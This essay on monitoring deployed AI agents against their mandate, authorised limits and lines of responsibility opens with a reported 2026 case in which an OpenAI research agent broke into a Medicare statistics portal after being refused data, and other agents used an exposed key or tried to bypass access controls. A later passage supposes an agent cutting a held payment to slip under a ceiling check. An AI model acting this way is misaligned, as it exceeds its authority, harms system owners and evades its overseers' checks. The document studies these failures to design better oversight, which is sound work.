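# Monitoring deployed AI systems against their mandates, authorised limits and lines of responsibility

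## The three questions that approval at launch leaves open

Monitoring a deployed AI system means observing it at work and comparing what it does with what was approved. An organisation usually approves a system once, before launch, after running tests and reviewing documents. It approves the system for a purpose, within limits, and under named people. Any of these conditions can later fail without an error message while the system keeps running normally, so three questions stay open for as long as it is in use. Does the goal the system pursues in practice still serve the approved purpose? Do its actions and abilities stay within what the organisation authorised? Can a person answer for each thing it does?

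An incident in Australia in 2026 raised all three, and its public record is unusually full.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model by setting it research questions to answer from the internet. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was running as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with tools to complete a task. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on the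 public health insurance scheme. When it could not get certain information there, it used the public reporting page to run commands on the server without an account or password. It opened internal files and wrote files of its own.

The access took place on 18 June by OpenAI's dating, which was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing old training runs after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access on the dates given at a later parliamentary hearing (83 if both dates are in Australian time). OpenAI emailed the notice to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email.

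The damage was small. The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, and OpenAI found no sign that its model had read anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The model was internal, not a deployed product, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But it was working on the live internet, against other people's machines, with a purpose and limits that OpenAI had set, and those are the conditions of deployment that matter for the three questions.

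The first question is about purpose. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which is reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), explains that the research tasks train a model to find and analyse publicly available information. OpenAI's models are supposed to answer from published statistics. By the same account, the agent read source code and system files because it was still looking for the spending figure. A check on whether the agent was "on task" would therefore have shown nothing wrong, even though the agent had lost the point of the exercise. Perhaps the training rewarded the answer regardless of how the agent reached it. This is a guess, though it would explain the behaviour.

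On the question of limits, OpenAI said plainly that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It is less clear whether its models exceeded their limits at the other Australian sites they visited that month. Marles described those visits as apparently "entirely normal", but OpenAI's fuller statement a few days later casts doubt on that. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it could not tell how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own policies. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to get round access controls and failed.

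The case looks worst on responsibility. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but nobody told the server's owner for another 29 days. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling the hearing on 6 October that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures. The notice was also flawed. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the September statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review may have found more in the interval, or the two texts may use the word differently, but a server's owner needs to know which, because stolen credentials have to be changed. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports have to be timely, complete and correctly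 addressed and that OpenAI's was none of these, as The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relayed from the broadcaster ABC.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

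### The terms

The *operator* (the "deployer" in the European Union's AI Act) is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and decides what it may do. The *provider* builds or supplies the model or system. OpenAI was both in June 2026. A hospital or city office that buys a system is only the operator, and it usually knows far less about the model than the provider does.

An operator's *mandate* is the purpose for which law, policy or an internal decision entitles it to use the system. The *optimisation target* is the measure that training, instructions or tuning in practice push the system to improve. The two rarely match, because a mandate describes an institution's purpose, while a target has to be something a machine can score. For example, the mandate may be to train a model to work with public information, while the target is to produce the correct spending figure. On most research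 questions, scoring well on the target also serves the mandate. On the skin-medicine question, however, the agent could not find the figure by the open route, and pursuing the target no longer served the mandate.

A discussion of limits needs to distinguish three words that people use loosely. *Authority* is what the institution has decided the system may do. *Permission* is what the system's credentials and tools technically let it do. *Capability* is what the system would succeed in doing if it tried, even if it never has. The exposed key in Victoria gave the agents permission in this sense but left their authority in doubt. At the Medicare portal, the agent had neither an account nor OpenAI's approval, and got in through capability alone. An operator that checks only accounts and access rights is auditing permission, and would have found nothing wrong with the agent on 17 June.

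The *authorised limits* specify in writing which actions, data, amounts and recipients the system is permitted, and how much autonomy it has. A *line of responsibility* is the recorded chain from an action back to a person who has both the duty to answer for it and the power to stop it. An engineer who can shut an agent down but doesn't have to answer for its actions does not complete the chain, and neither does an executive who answers for actions he had no means of stopping. The *baseline* is the approved written description of the mandate, limits and responsibilities. *Drift* is any unapproved change from the baseline in behaviour, inputs or outcomes.

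*Monitoring* here means observing the system as it runs, or soon enough afterwards to matter. *Enforcement* means blocking an action, and *auditing* means reconstructing what happened and judging it later. OpenAI's response to the Australian case includes all three. It enforced a limit by cutting live internet access in the research environments, which now get cached pages instead. It expanded the monitoring that pages a team for urgent human review. It is also auditing its agents' test runs back to November 2025, Kwon told the hearing, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026).

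The distinction matters in practice because enforcement, monitoring and auditing fail in different ways. Enforcement stops only what someone thought to forbid, and only where they put the barrier. The portal's refusals were enforcement, and the agent got around them. Monitoring can catch actions that no rule covers, but only if someone is watching for the right sign and can act on it. Auditing comes late by design and depends entirely on records. OpenAI could discover the June access in August because it still had the runs to review. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity. There is a little outside support for this claim, since shortly before the hearing OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, but one prompt notice doesn't show how many cases its monitoring misses.

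### Why an approval goes out of date

Even a careful, accurate launch review may not stay true, partly because it describes only a sample of the system's behaviour. A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. In an invented example, a city housing-benefit office uses an agent that handles 4,000 claims a week and may pay up to £500 without sign-off. If the agent acts outside its limits in one claim in 10,000, independently from claim to claim, a launch test of 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of finding no breaches (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905). The same agent, unchanged, will breach its limits about 21 times a year in service.

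Tests can also mislead about how a model behaves in typical cases. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

The system itself also changes after approval. The provider may replace or retune the model without changing the product's name, leaving the operator with an approval for the previous model. Practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted described difficulty keeping up with vendors' releases and checking new features against policy before they go live. New tools can also make an approval out of date, even when the model stays the same. For example, an agent that can both read claimants' files and send email can send those files outside the organisation, even though each tool passed its own review.

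Changes caused by accumulated memory are harder to see, because they happen without a new version number or any installation. Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so how such an agent handles a later claim depends partly on what it wrote down during earlier ones. If it records a wrong shortcut in its second week, it may apply that shortcut from then on.

People's behaviour changes too. Caseworkers who read every draft letter in the first month may be approving them unread by the sixth. Claimants learn which phrases get a claim through. One workshop participant in the Rao study called the way users change their behaviour around a system "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone could document it. Another said the stakes depend on who is using the system, for instance children or doctors. The mandate can also change, as when a legislature amends the benefit rules and the agent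 keeps correctly applying the old ones.

An agent may also delegate part of its task to a second agent, perhaps another company's, with its own tools and credentials. The approval described the first agent. The first agent's limits apply to the second only if someone built the system that way, and even then the two agents together may exceed them. For example, two agents that each respect a £500 ceiling can pay the same claimant £800 between them. Delegation also lengthens the chain back to a responsible person at the point where records are likely to be least complete.

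Of these causes, model updates and new tools arrive on a specific date, so an operator that keeps a change log can treat each one as a reason to approve the system again. Memory, habits and rare random actions have no such date, and the operator can find them only by observing the running system.

### How far existing practice reaches

The fullest recent survey of that observation is the Rao study, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. A NIST team, mostly from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote the study. The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside specialists, and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. The acknowledgements mention about 200 external experts, and the methods appendix gives a total of more than 250 participants, though the attendance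 it lists for the three meetings (33, 26 and 157) adds up to 216. The team also reviewed literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

The study describes what practitioners find hard about monitoring, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings, and the literature it covers stops at June 2025, a year before the Medicare access. Its central finding is that stakeholders agree deployed systems need monitoring but lack trusted methods and standards for doing it. Participants said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, whether anyone had set performance baselines, and what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. The study lists the difference between monitoring and an audit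 among its open questions, and its definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement after launch.

Monitoring is difficult partly because the right metrics depend on the use. A metric that suits a chatbot for shoppers will not suit a benefits agent, so standard tools are hard to build. Correct answers to compare against are also often late, expensive or missing once a system is in service. Participants raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This relates to the purpose question, because an operator that watches only the optimisation target will see it improve whether or not the system is serving its purpose.

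Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. These can be compared with the three questions of purpose, limits and responsibility, although none of the categories was designed around them.

| Category | What it measures | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Purpose, if the intention is written down and still right; some changes in capability |
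| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | None directly, though its logs can supply evidence for all three |
| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system, including transparency and quality | Purpose, as users experience it; a little of responsibility |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Limits, chiefly where an outsider is the threat |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Limits, and any part of the mandate that is in law or policy |
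| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing | Purpose, at the scale of a society |

Neither functionality monitoring nor monitoring of large-scale impacts checks whether a system still serves its purpose. Functionality monitoring takes the intention as given, and large-scale impacts are far too broad a measure to show a housing office whether its agent still serves housing policy. Limits are better covered. Security monitoring deals with some of them, but it mainly protects systems from outside threats, and in the Medicare case the threat came from the system itself. The only threat of that kind it covers is deceptive behaviour by the model, which it tries to detect. Compliance monitoring would cover the remaining limits if operators did more of it, but it had one of the smaller shares of both the workshop statements and the literature.

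The study has no category for responsibility. Participants raise it among the open questions, asking who should monitor, who is responsible for remediating incidents, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One could defend the omission on the grounds that the study covers only the AI system and the components that interact directly with it, while who must answer for the system is a fact about the organisation and would be recorded in a staff chart rather than a log.

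The defence works only if the staff chart stays accurate while the system runs, and an agent can make it wrong without anyone editing it. If two agents share one login, the record no longer shows which of them acted, or for whom. An agent can also delegate work to another company, or act while the named officer is asleep and has given nobody else the power to stop it. Each of these leaves, or should leave, a trace in the system's records, so an operator can check for it as it checks for overpayments. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI lacked a person whose job was to ring Canberra. An empty field beside a logged incident would have shown this on the first day.

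## Writing the mandate, the limits and the responsibilities as checkable conditions

Monitoring can flag an empty field only if someone has already specified in the baseline what belongs there. If the baseline's only entry is that an agent "supports staff in processing claims", no observation could contradict it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, lists what an operator should specify for each condition it monitors:

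- the assumption or constraint that the condition protects;
- the signal that bears on it, and how often the signal updates;
- the threshold or rule that shows the assumption no longer holds;
- the required response and its deadline;
- the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event.

The survey covers machines that can injure people, and many of its signals, such as grasp quality and distance from a person, have no counterpart in an office. The five fields still apply there because none of them requires a machine with a body.

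The deadline for responding is the easiest field to leave out. According to the survey, detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes after safe intervention has become infeasible. The deadline therefore has to depend on when the harm would occur. If an office sends its payments to the bank at 6 p.m., someone has to respond to a suspect payment before then, even if a weekly meeting would be more convenient.

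The survey also warns against broad labels such as "indoor operation", which is too vague a boundary for a robot because it omits the variables that affect risk. "Benefits administration" would be too vague for an agent for the same reason. Evidence that a system is fit for use applies only to one combination of system version, task, environment and authority. A baseline should therefore start with the model version, the tools, the edition of the rules, the name of the approver and the date.

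### The benefit office

The housing-benefit office and all its figures are fictional. It handles 4,000 claims a week, or 800 a working day. The agent reads each claim and the supporting documents, checks income against a government database, writes to households for missing evidence, calculates the award and pays it. It may pay up to £500 without sign-off, and it may close a claim when a household has ignored two reminders. It may not refuse a claim or change anyone's bank details. The agent works day and night, and its payments go to the bank at 6 p.m. on working days.

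The baseline involves four roles. The head of benefits answers for the scheme. The payments manager answers for individual payments and can freeze them. A duty officer on a rota can stop the agent at any hour. The review lead organises the caseworkers who re-examine finished claims.

The office's mandate is to pay eligible households correctly and on time. Its optimisation target is the share of claims closed within five working days, and every month the office adjusts the agent's instructions to raise that share. The target does not measure whether a payment was correct. A claim also counts as closed when the household got nothing because a letter went unanswered.

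### Turning a norm into a control

Only some of what the office has promised can become a rule that a machine enforces. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for identifying which promises can. Koch's starting point is that governance standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, describe objectives and processes, so an organisation can satisfy one while its agent runs without any meaningful control.

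The method begins with one objective from a standard, a law or an internal policy. The organisation rewrites the objective as seven entries: the actor, the type of action, the resource, the precondition, the decision, the evidence and the owner. The decision can be to allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, rewrite it or only log it. Next, the organisation judges whether the resulting control is suited to runtime enforcement and assigns it to one of three layers: design-time controls, which determine what the agent can reach; runtime controls, which intervene as it acts; or assurance, which covers audits and reviews afterwards. Finally, it specifies the evidence and the owner.

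Koch's entries suit single actions, and the robot survey's five fields suit anything that an operator watches over time. A baseline needs an actor and a piece of evidence, which only Koch's entries include, and an assumption and a deadline, which only the survey's fields include.

The £500 ceiling can be rewritten as a checkable condition. The actor is the agent, the action is a payment, and the resource is the benefit account. The precondition is harder to write because "up to £500" could mean per payment, per claim or per household, and a per-payment limit would let an agent pay £900 in two parts. The office settles on £500 per household per week, counting payments by every agent it runs. This makes the ceiling a path policy, a rule that covers the steps so far as well as the next one. If the weekly total stays within £500, or an officer has approved the excess, the decision is to allow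 the payment; otherwise it goes to a caseworker. The evidence is a signed record of the amount, the running total and the decision, and the owner is the payments manager.

Koch would enforce a control at runtime only if it passes four tests, and the ceiling passes them all.

1. *The event is observable beforehand.* The amount and the household's number are in the payment request before any money moves.
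2. *The rule is determinate.* It takes one addition and one comparison.
3. *The intervention is tolerable.* Suppose one claim in ten goes over the ceiling, or 80 a day. At six minutes each, sign-off takes eight hours, one caseworker's day. With a ceiling of £100 that seven claims in ten exceeded, it would take 56 hours a day, and the same rule would fail.
4. *Later review would be too late.* The office may never recover money that a household has already spent.

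"Treat claimants fairly" does badly on the same tests. The agent decides one claim at a time, but unfairness often appears only when someone compares claims, for example if self-employed households have to send twice as many documents as employees on the same income. People also disagree about which differences are unfair, so there is no precise rule. Holding every claim until a person judged its treatment fair would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The result on the fourth test is mixed, because the office can usually pay arrears to a household it treated badly, but arrears do little for a family that has lost its home in the meantime.

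The norm is therefore checked by sampling and review. Each month caseworkers compare pairs of claims from similar households and look for differences in treatment that they can't explain. Koch divides the requirements for a purchasing agent in the same way. He uses runtime checks for its approved-vendor list and €5,000 approval threshold, but relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions for the requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable".

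Koch may concede slightly too much here, because part of that last requirement is precise enough to check. Before sending a refusal letter, the benefit office can check that it gives a reason and explains how to appeal. Splitting the norm this way lets the office enforce the determinate part and leaves less for the reviewers. The risk, which Koch describes, is that translating a broad requirement into a control may narrow it into a misleading heuristic. For example, if every district had to have the same refusal rate, the office could comply by refusing eligible households in the district with the lowest rate.

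Koch presents his criteria as heuristics and has not tested the method on a live deployment. The method helps an organisation decide where a control belongs, but it provides no evidence of how well the control will work.

### Action-space and autonomy

A written limit must also cover how freely the agent may act within it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can read any file but change none has a small action-space, even if it chooses every step itself. If an agent can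 deploy software but needs approval at each step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy.

The first edition dates from 22 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly (2026). Version 1.5 replaced it on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated that version on 5 June. Another edition may follow, as Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, has said the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

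The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The office uses all four for a single agent because the right level depends on the action.

| Level | The human's part | In the benefit office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Refusals: the agent drafts, a caseworker decides |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Claims with irregular self-employed income |
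| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Payments that take a household above £500 in a week |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | Reading evidence, sending reminders, payments within the ceiling |

A baseline must also list the actions an agent may not take at all, which the levels leave out. Dayos, a software company whose case study appears in the framework, set such limits for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent now resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The case study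 illustrates how to sort requests, but it gives the money saved and no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

IMDA's framework gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space, but defines action-space by tools and permissions. An operator that used this definition as its written limit would only be recording what the credentials allow. The nightly comparison of the written limits with the permissions would then always pass, even if the permissions were broader than the office intended. The office has to write its limits first, based on what it has decided, and then set the permissions.

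For that second step, IMDA advises choosing limits that the agent cannot bypass. The office gives the agent no tool for changing bank details, which is more reliable than instructing it not to use one. IMDA also recommends that authorisations cover a narrow scope, expire after a set time or session, and stay with the agent that received them. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to authorise an agent to do more than they may do themselves, so a caseworker who can approve payments of up to £2,000 cannot authorise the agent to pay £3,000.

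### When power and ability come apart

Permissions that match the written limits at launch can stop matching them later. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways this can happen. It defines *institutional power* as a capacity, conferred by a legal or social framework, to change institutional facts by acting, which is close to authority. *Ability* is what an agent can physically bring about in its environment, whether it has a key or can force the lock, so it includes both permission and capability.

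Their model represents the work as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources and stages of the process. An agent is able to take an action if the diagram assigns the action to it and all the tokens that the action needs are present. A separate list holds the powers and duties currently in force, and rules add or remove entries as events occur. The model then tests two requirements at every state the process can reach:

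- If agent *a* can take action *t* now, *a* must hold a power covering *t*, or can(*a*, *t*) → pow(*a*, *t*). A breach means that the agent is able but not empowered.
- If *a* holds a power or duty, some action that would exercise or fulfil it must still be open to *a*, now or later. A breach means that the agent is empowered, or obliged, but not able.

The example is a broker who sells goods for an owner. The owner instructs him to sell, and then he becomes insolvent. In the model, which deliberately simplifies the law, insolvency ends his mandate. But he still has the goods and the instruction, so he can in practice sell them without the legal power to do so. If he sells before becoming insolvent, he still has the power to sell after the goods are gone. And if a creditor seizes the goods after the instruction, he still has a duty to sell them but cannot fulfil it.

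The benefit office can end up in the broker's first position without anyone misbehaving. Suppose the council's resolution authorising the scheme runs until 31 March, and the council forgets to renew it. On 1 April the agent's credentials still work. Another 800 claims arrive, the payments stay under the ceiling and go to the right accounts, and the share of claims closed within five days stays the same. The mandate has lapsed, but neither the optimisation target nor any check on individual payments can reveal this.

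Sending the agent's team a memo would not stop the payments. Marino and colleagues prove that in their model no change to the rules about powers can remove an ability. This follows almost directly from how they built the model, since its rules never block an action, but in practice someone still has to change the payment system itself. The office can tie the agent's payment credential to the resolution, so that both expire together. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes a similar arrangement in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director issues a credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and a ceiling on the bank transfer. With automatic expiry, though, if the council renews the scheme two days late, households wait two days for their rent money unless caseworkers have another lawful way to pay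 them.

The opposite mismatch is a power or duty that its holder is unable to carry out, and the model's repair is to remove that power or duty. That works for a power to sell goods that no longer exist. It would be a mistake for a duty officer who must stop the agent in an emergency but lost access to the stop control when the office changed its login system. Deleting her duty would remove the mismatch but leave nobody to stop the agent. Marino and colleagues allow only repairs that take something away, and say that adding an ability needs independent justification. Here the justification is obvious, and the office should restore her access.

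They also require a repair to preserve outcomes that the designer has listed, because an empty process would satisfy the other two requirements. Similarly, an agent that the office has switched off never exceeds a limit, so it would meet every condition in a baseline made only of prohibitions. The conditions covering the agent's purpose therefore have to include some that an idle or obstructive agent would fail.

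### The office's baseline

The table applies all this to the benefit office. The numbers, again, are invented.

| Condition | Assumption it protects | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: correct decisions | A closed claim has had the right outcome | Each week caseworkers decide 200 random closed claims afresh | More than 8 wrong | From the next working day the agent only proposes payments | Head of benefits |
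| Purpose: abandoned claims | Speed does not come from dropping households | Daily share of closures due to unanswered letters | Above 6% for five working days (4% at launch) | The agent stops closing such claims the same day | Review lead |
| Purpose: fair treatment | Similar households get similar treatment | Monthly review of 40 matched pairs of claims | Three or more differences that reviewers cannot explain | Report within five working days, with a list of claims to reopen | Head of benefits |
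| Purpose: legal basis | The scheme is in force and the agent applies its current rules | Nightly comparison with the council's register | Any difference, or expiry within 30 days | On a difference, no payments until someone corrects it; on a coming expiry, a renewal or handover plan within ten working days | Head of benefits |
| Limits: amount | No household receives over £500 a week without sign-off | Running total across all agents, before each payment | Above £500 and no sign-off | Hold the payment at once; caseworker's decision within one working day | Payments manager |
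| Limits: recipient | Money reaches the household's own account | Account in the payment request against the account a caseworker verified | Any mismatch | Hold before the 6 p.m. bank run; contact the household within two working days | Payments manager |
| Limits: access | The agent's permissions match its authority | Nightly comparison of its tools and credentials with the approved list | Any extra item | Remove it within an hour | Duty officer |
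| Responsibility: power to stop | Someone can stop the agent at any hour | At the start of each shift the duty officer stops a test copy | Test failed, or not done within 15 minutes | Payments stop automatically until a test succeeds | Head of benefits |
| Responsibility: named person | Someone answers for each payment and can freeze it | Officer's name in the payment record against the current staff list | Blank, or a person without that power | Hold the payment; name an officer before the next bank run | Head of benefits |

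The conditions on amount, recipient and named person can stop a payment before it happens. The conditions on legal basis, access and the power to stop compare the state of the system with a document or a test, so they can fail on a day when the agent does nothing unusual. The conditions in the first three rows depend on samples and rates, so they detect faults more slowly. A fault that begins on a Monday may affect thousands of claims before the weekly sample shows it.

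The last column names one role in each row. IMDA gives broader advice on dividing responsibility among teams and suppliers, but each condition needs one person who can settle the matter that day. That person must also be independent of the results they judge. If the payments manager decided whether payments had a proper owner, she would often be ruling on her own record, so the row for that condition names the head of benefits.

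The checks can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts among the causes, and recommends that operators specify how each monitor behaves when it fails. For the office, the simplest rule is to treat a missing result as a bad one. If the nightly comparison with the council's register does not run, payments wait until someone does the comparison by hand. IMDA likewise recommends denying an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it.

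### When the mandate is vague or contested

A sceptic could accept the rows on bank accounts and credentials and still reject the rows on the scheme's purpose. To apply "the correct payment to eligible households on time", the office may have to decide whether two adults at one address are a couple, or whether the deadline runs from when a claim arrives or from when its evidence is complete. Councillors may also disagree about what the scheme is for, with some believing it exists to keep people housed and others that its first duty is to prevent fraud. Koch says that norms such as fairness and proportionality cannot become deterministic rules without substantial simplification. That simplification is not neutral, because whoever writes the threshold may settle a political dispute in favour of whichever side's concerns are easier to count.

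This is a good argument against treating the conditions as a definition of the mandate. It is a weaker argument against writing them at all, because the office already uses a specification. The target "closed within five working days" is precise, and the agent's instructions change every month to improve performance against it. If the office wrote no conditions about the scheme's purpose, that target would be the only account of the purpose used in practice.

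The conditions can also reveal failures without defining the mandate. Every councillor would consider a payment incorrect if it went to someone who died last year or was made under an expired scheme. If a condition like that fails, the agent is failing its mandate. But an agent could satisfy all nine rows and still serve the scheme badly in some respect that nobody wrote down. The office should therefore report a week without failures as "no failure found on these conditions" rather than "on mandate".

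Where two readings remain in dispute, the office can measure both by recording the time from the arrival of the claim and the time from the arrival of complete evidence. Suppose the first rises from nine days to fifteen while the second stays at four. The agent may be asking for more documents than it needs, or households may be finding its requests harder to answer. Measuring only one of these times could have hidden the change. The head of benefits can take both figures to the councillors, who have the authority to say which delay the scheme is supposed to prevent.

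## What to record, and where to record it

To give the councillors both waiting times, the benefit office needs three dates for every claim: when the claim arrived, when the household's evidence was complete, and when the payment went out. If its case system stores only the first and last, the office cannot calculate the second waiting time, and no later analysis will recover the missing date. An operator should therefore use the questions in its baseline to decide which fields to record. If it starts from whatever its software already logs, it may discover the gaps only during a dispute.

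### One missing field

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state this dependence in *Auditable Agents* as a proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against a record. A check can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the rule is undecidable from the record. A rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from the records of every step in the run that could supply it. Logging more events of the same kind does not help, because their records would lack the same field.

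The office requires an authorised caseworker to sign off any payment that brings a household above £500 in a week. To check this, an auditor needs the household's running total, the time of the payment, the time of the sign-off and the name of the person who gave it. If the log stores "approved: yes" and a time but no name, the office cannot show that an authorised caseworker approved any of these payments, even though it logs about 1.7 million events a year, at eight per claim.

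Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". The definition is also slightly too strict. If the sign-off came an hour after the payment, the office broke its rule no matter who the approver was. A missing field always prevents a finding of compliance, but the remaining evidence is sometimes enough to show a breach.

### Measuring a log

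The same paper defines measures of how much of a run a log has captured. The invented run below illustrates them. A household has already received £130 this week, and the agent now pays it £420, bringing the total to £550. To reconstruct a step, an auditor needs four fields: who acted, on what input, with what result, and when.

| Step | Phase | Entry in the log | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the claim file | Evidence | Yes | 4 of 4 |
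| 2. Agent queries the income database, which times out | Evidence | No | None |
| 3. Agent queries it again and gets an answer | Retry | Yes, without the income figure | 3 of 4 |
| 4. Agent runs the award calculator | Calculation | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 5. Agent requests payment; the ceiling check holds it | Hold | No | None |
| 6. Caseworker signs off the payment | Approval | Yes, without her name or what she reviewed | 2 of 4 |
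| 7. Agent requests payment again; the ledger accepts it | Payment | Yes, including the running total | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Agent writes to the household | Notice | Yes | 4 of 4 |

- *Action coverage* is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log at all. Here it is 6 out of 8, or 75%.
- *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields that survive, counting only the steps in the log. Here it is (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6, or 87.5%.
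- *Lifecycle coverage* is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the log. The run has seven. The hold is missing, and the retry looks like an ordinary first query because the failed attempt left no entry. That leaves 5 out of 7, or 71%. The companion measure, *gap burden*, is the amount of activity in the unidentified phases, here two steps.
- *Policy decidability* is the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log. Suppose there are four. The log is enough to check that the money went to the verified account and that a letter followed the same day. It is not enough to check that an authorised caseworker signed off, or that the calculation used the income figure from the database. The result is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

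Despite its 87.5% fidelity, the log leaves half the rules undecidable. Adding the caseworker's name would raise decidability to 75% but fidelity only to about 92%, because fidelity is an average that counts every field equally. Nian and colleagues do not say what values are good enough. The office has reason to insist on 100% decidability for the rules in its baseline, and it can use the other measures to find out why a rule falls short.

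All of these except decidability compare the log with what really happened. This is difficult in practice because events missing from the log can't be counted from the log alone. The office needs a second source for the true list of steps, such as a staged claim whose steps it already knows or the records of another system.

### Failures, refusals and approvals

Many logs record only completed actions, which is why steps 2 and 5 were missing. Suppose the agent had responded to the hold by submitting a new request for £370 instead of waiting for the caseworker. The household's weekly total would have been exactly £500, so the payment would have gone through without sign-off. A log of completed actions would have shown only a payment within the ceiling, and the household would have been £50 short. If the log also included the hold, anyone reading it could see that the agent lowered the amount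 immediately afterwards and could ask why.

Nian and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check blocked its first version. Unless the log includes the block, the rewritten message and the approval, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a retry that got round the policy.

The log should record each retry separately because a request that times out may still have succeeded. If the agent repeats a payment request after a timeout, the household may be paid twice. The log should also record fallbacks because they change the data behind a decision. When the income database is down, an agent might use last month's figure, and the award would look the same as one based on current data. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of a draft international standard, lists failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations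 and recovery steps among the things to log.

Sometimes it is worth recording that an expected event did not happen. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, a sign-off request that nobody has answered by the deadline is an event. To record it, the office has to log the start and end of each phase separately, so that a start without an end stands out. These markers also help to distinguish a phase that never took place from one that took place but was not logged.

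A yes-or-no column can't record every decision a control makes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or denying an action: pause it, escalate it, narrow the agent's powers, modify the request, defer it, or roll back its effect. If a control cuts a request from £420 to £370 and the log records only "allowed", an auditor would wrongly attribute the lower figure to the agent.

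### One payment in full

The table gives a complete record for step 7, the payment of £420. All its details are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Payment request, step 7 of the run for claim 20417; Thursday 24 September 2026, 15:42 |
| Agent | Benefits agent 1, using its own credential; instructions version 14 |
| Model | Release 3.2, as identified in the provider's reply to this call |
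| Task | Decide and pay claim 20417 under the council's current housing-benefit resolution |
| Inputs and sources | Income: government database, second query, 15:31. Rent: tenancy agreement from the household, 17 September. Already paid this week: £130, payment ledger. Account: number that a caseworker verified on 18 September |
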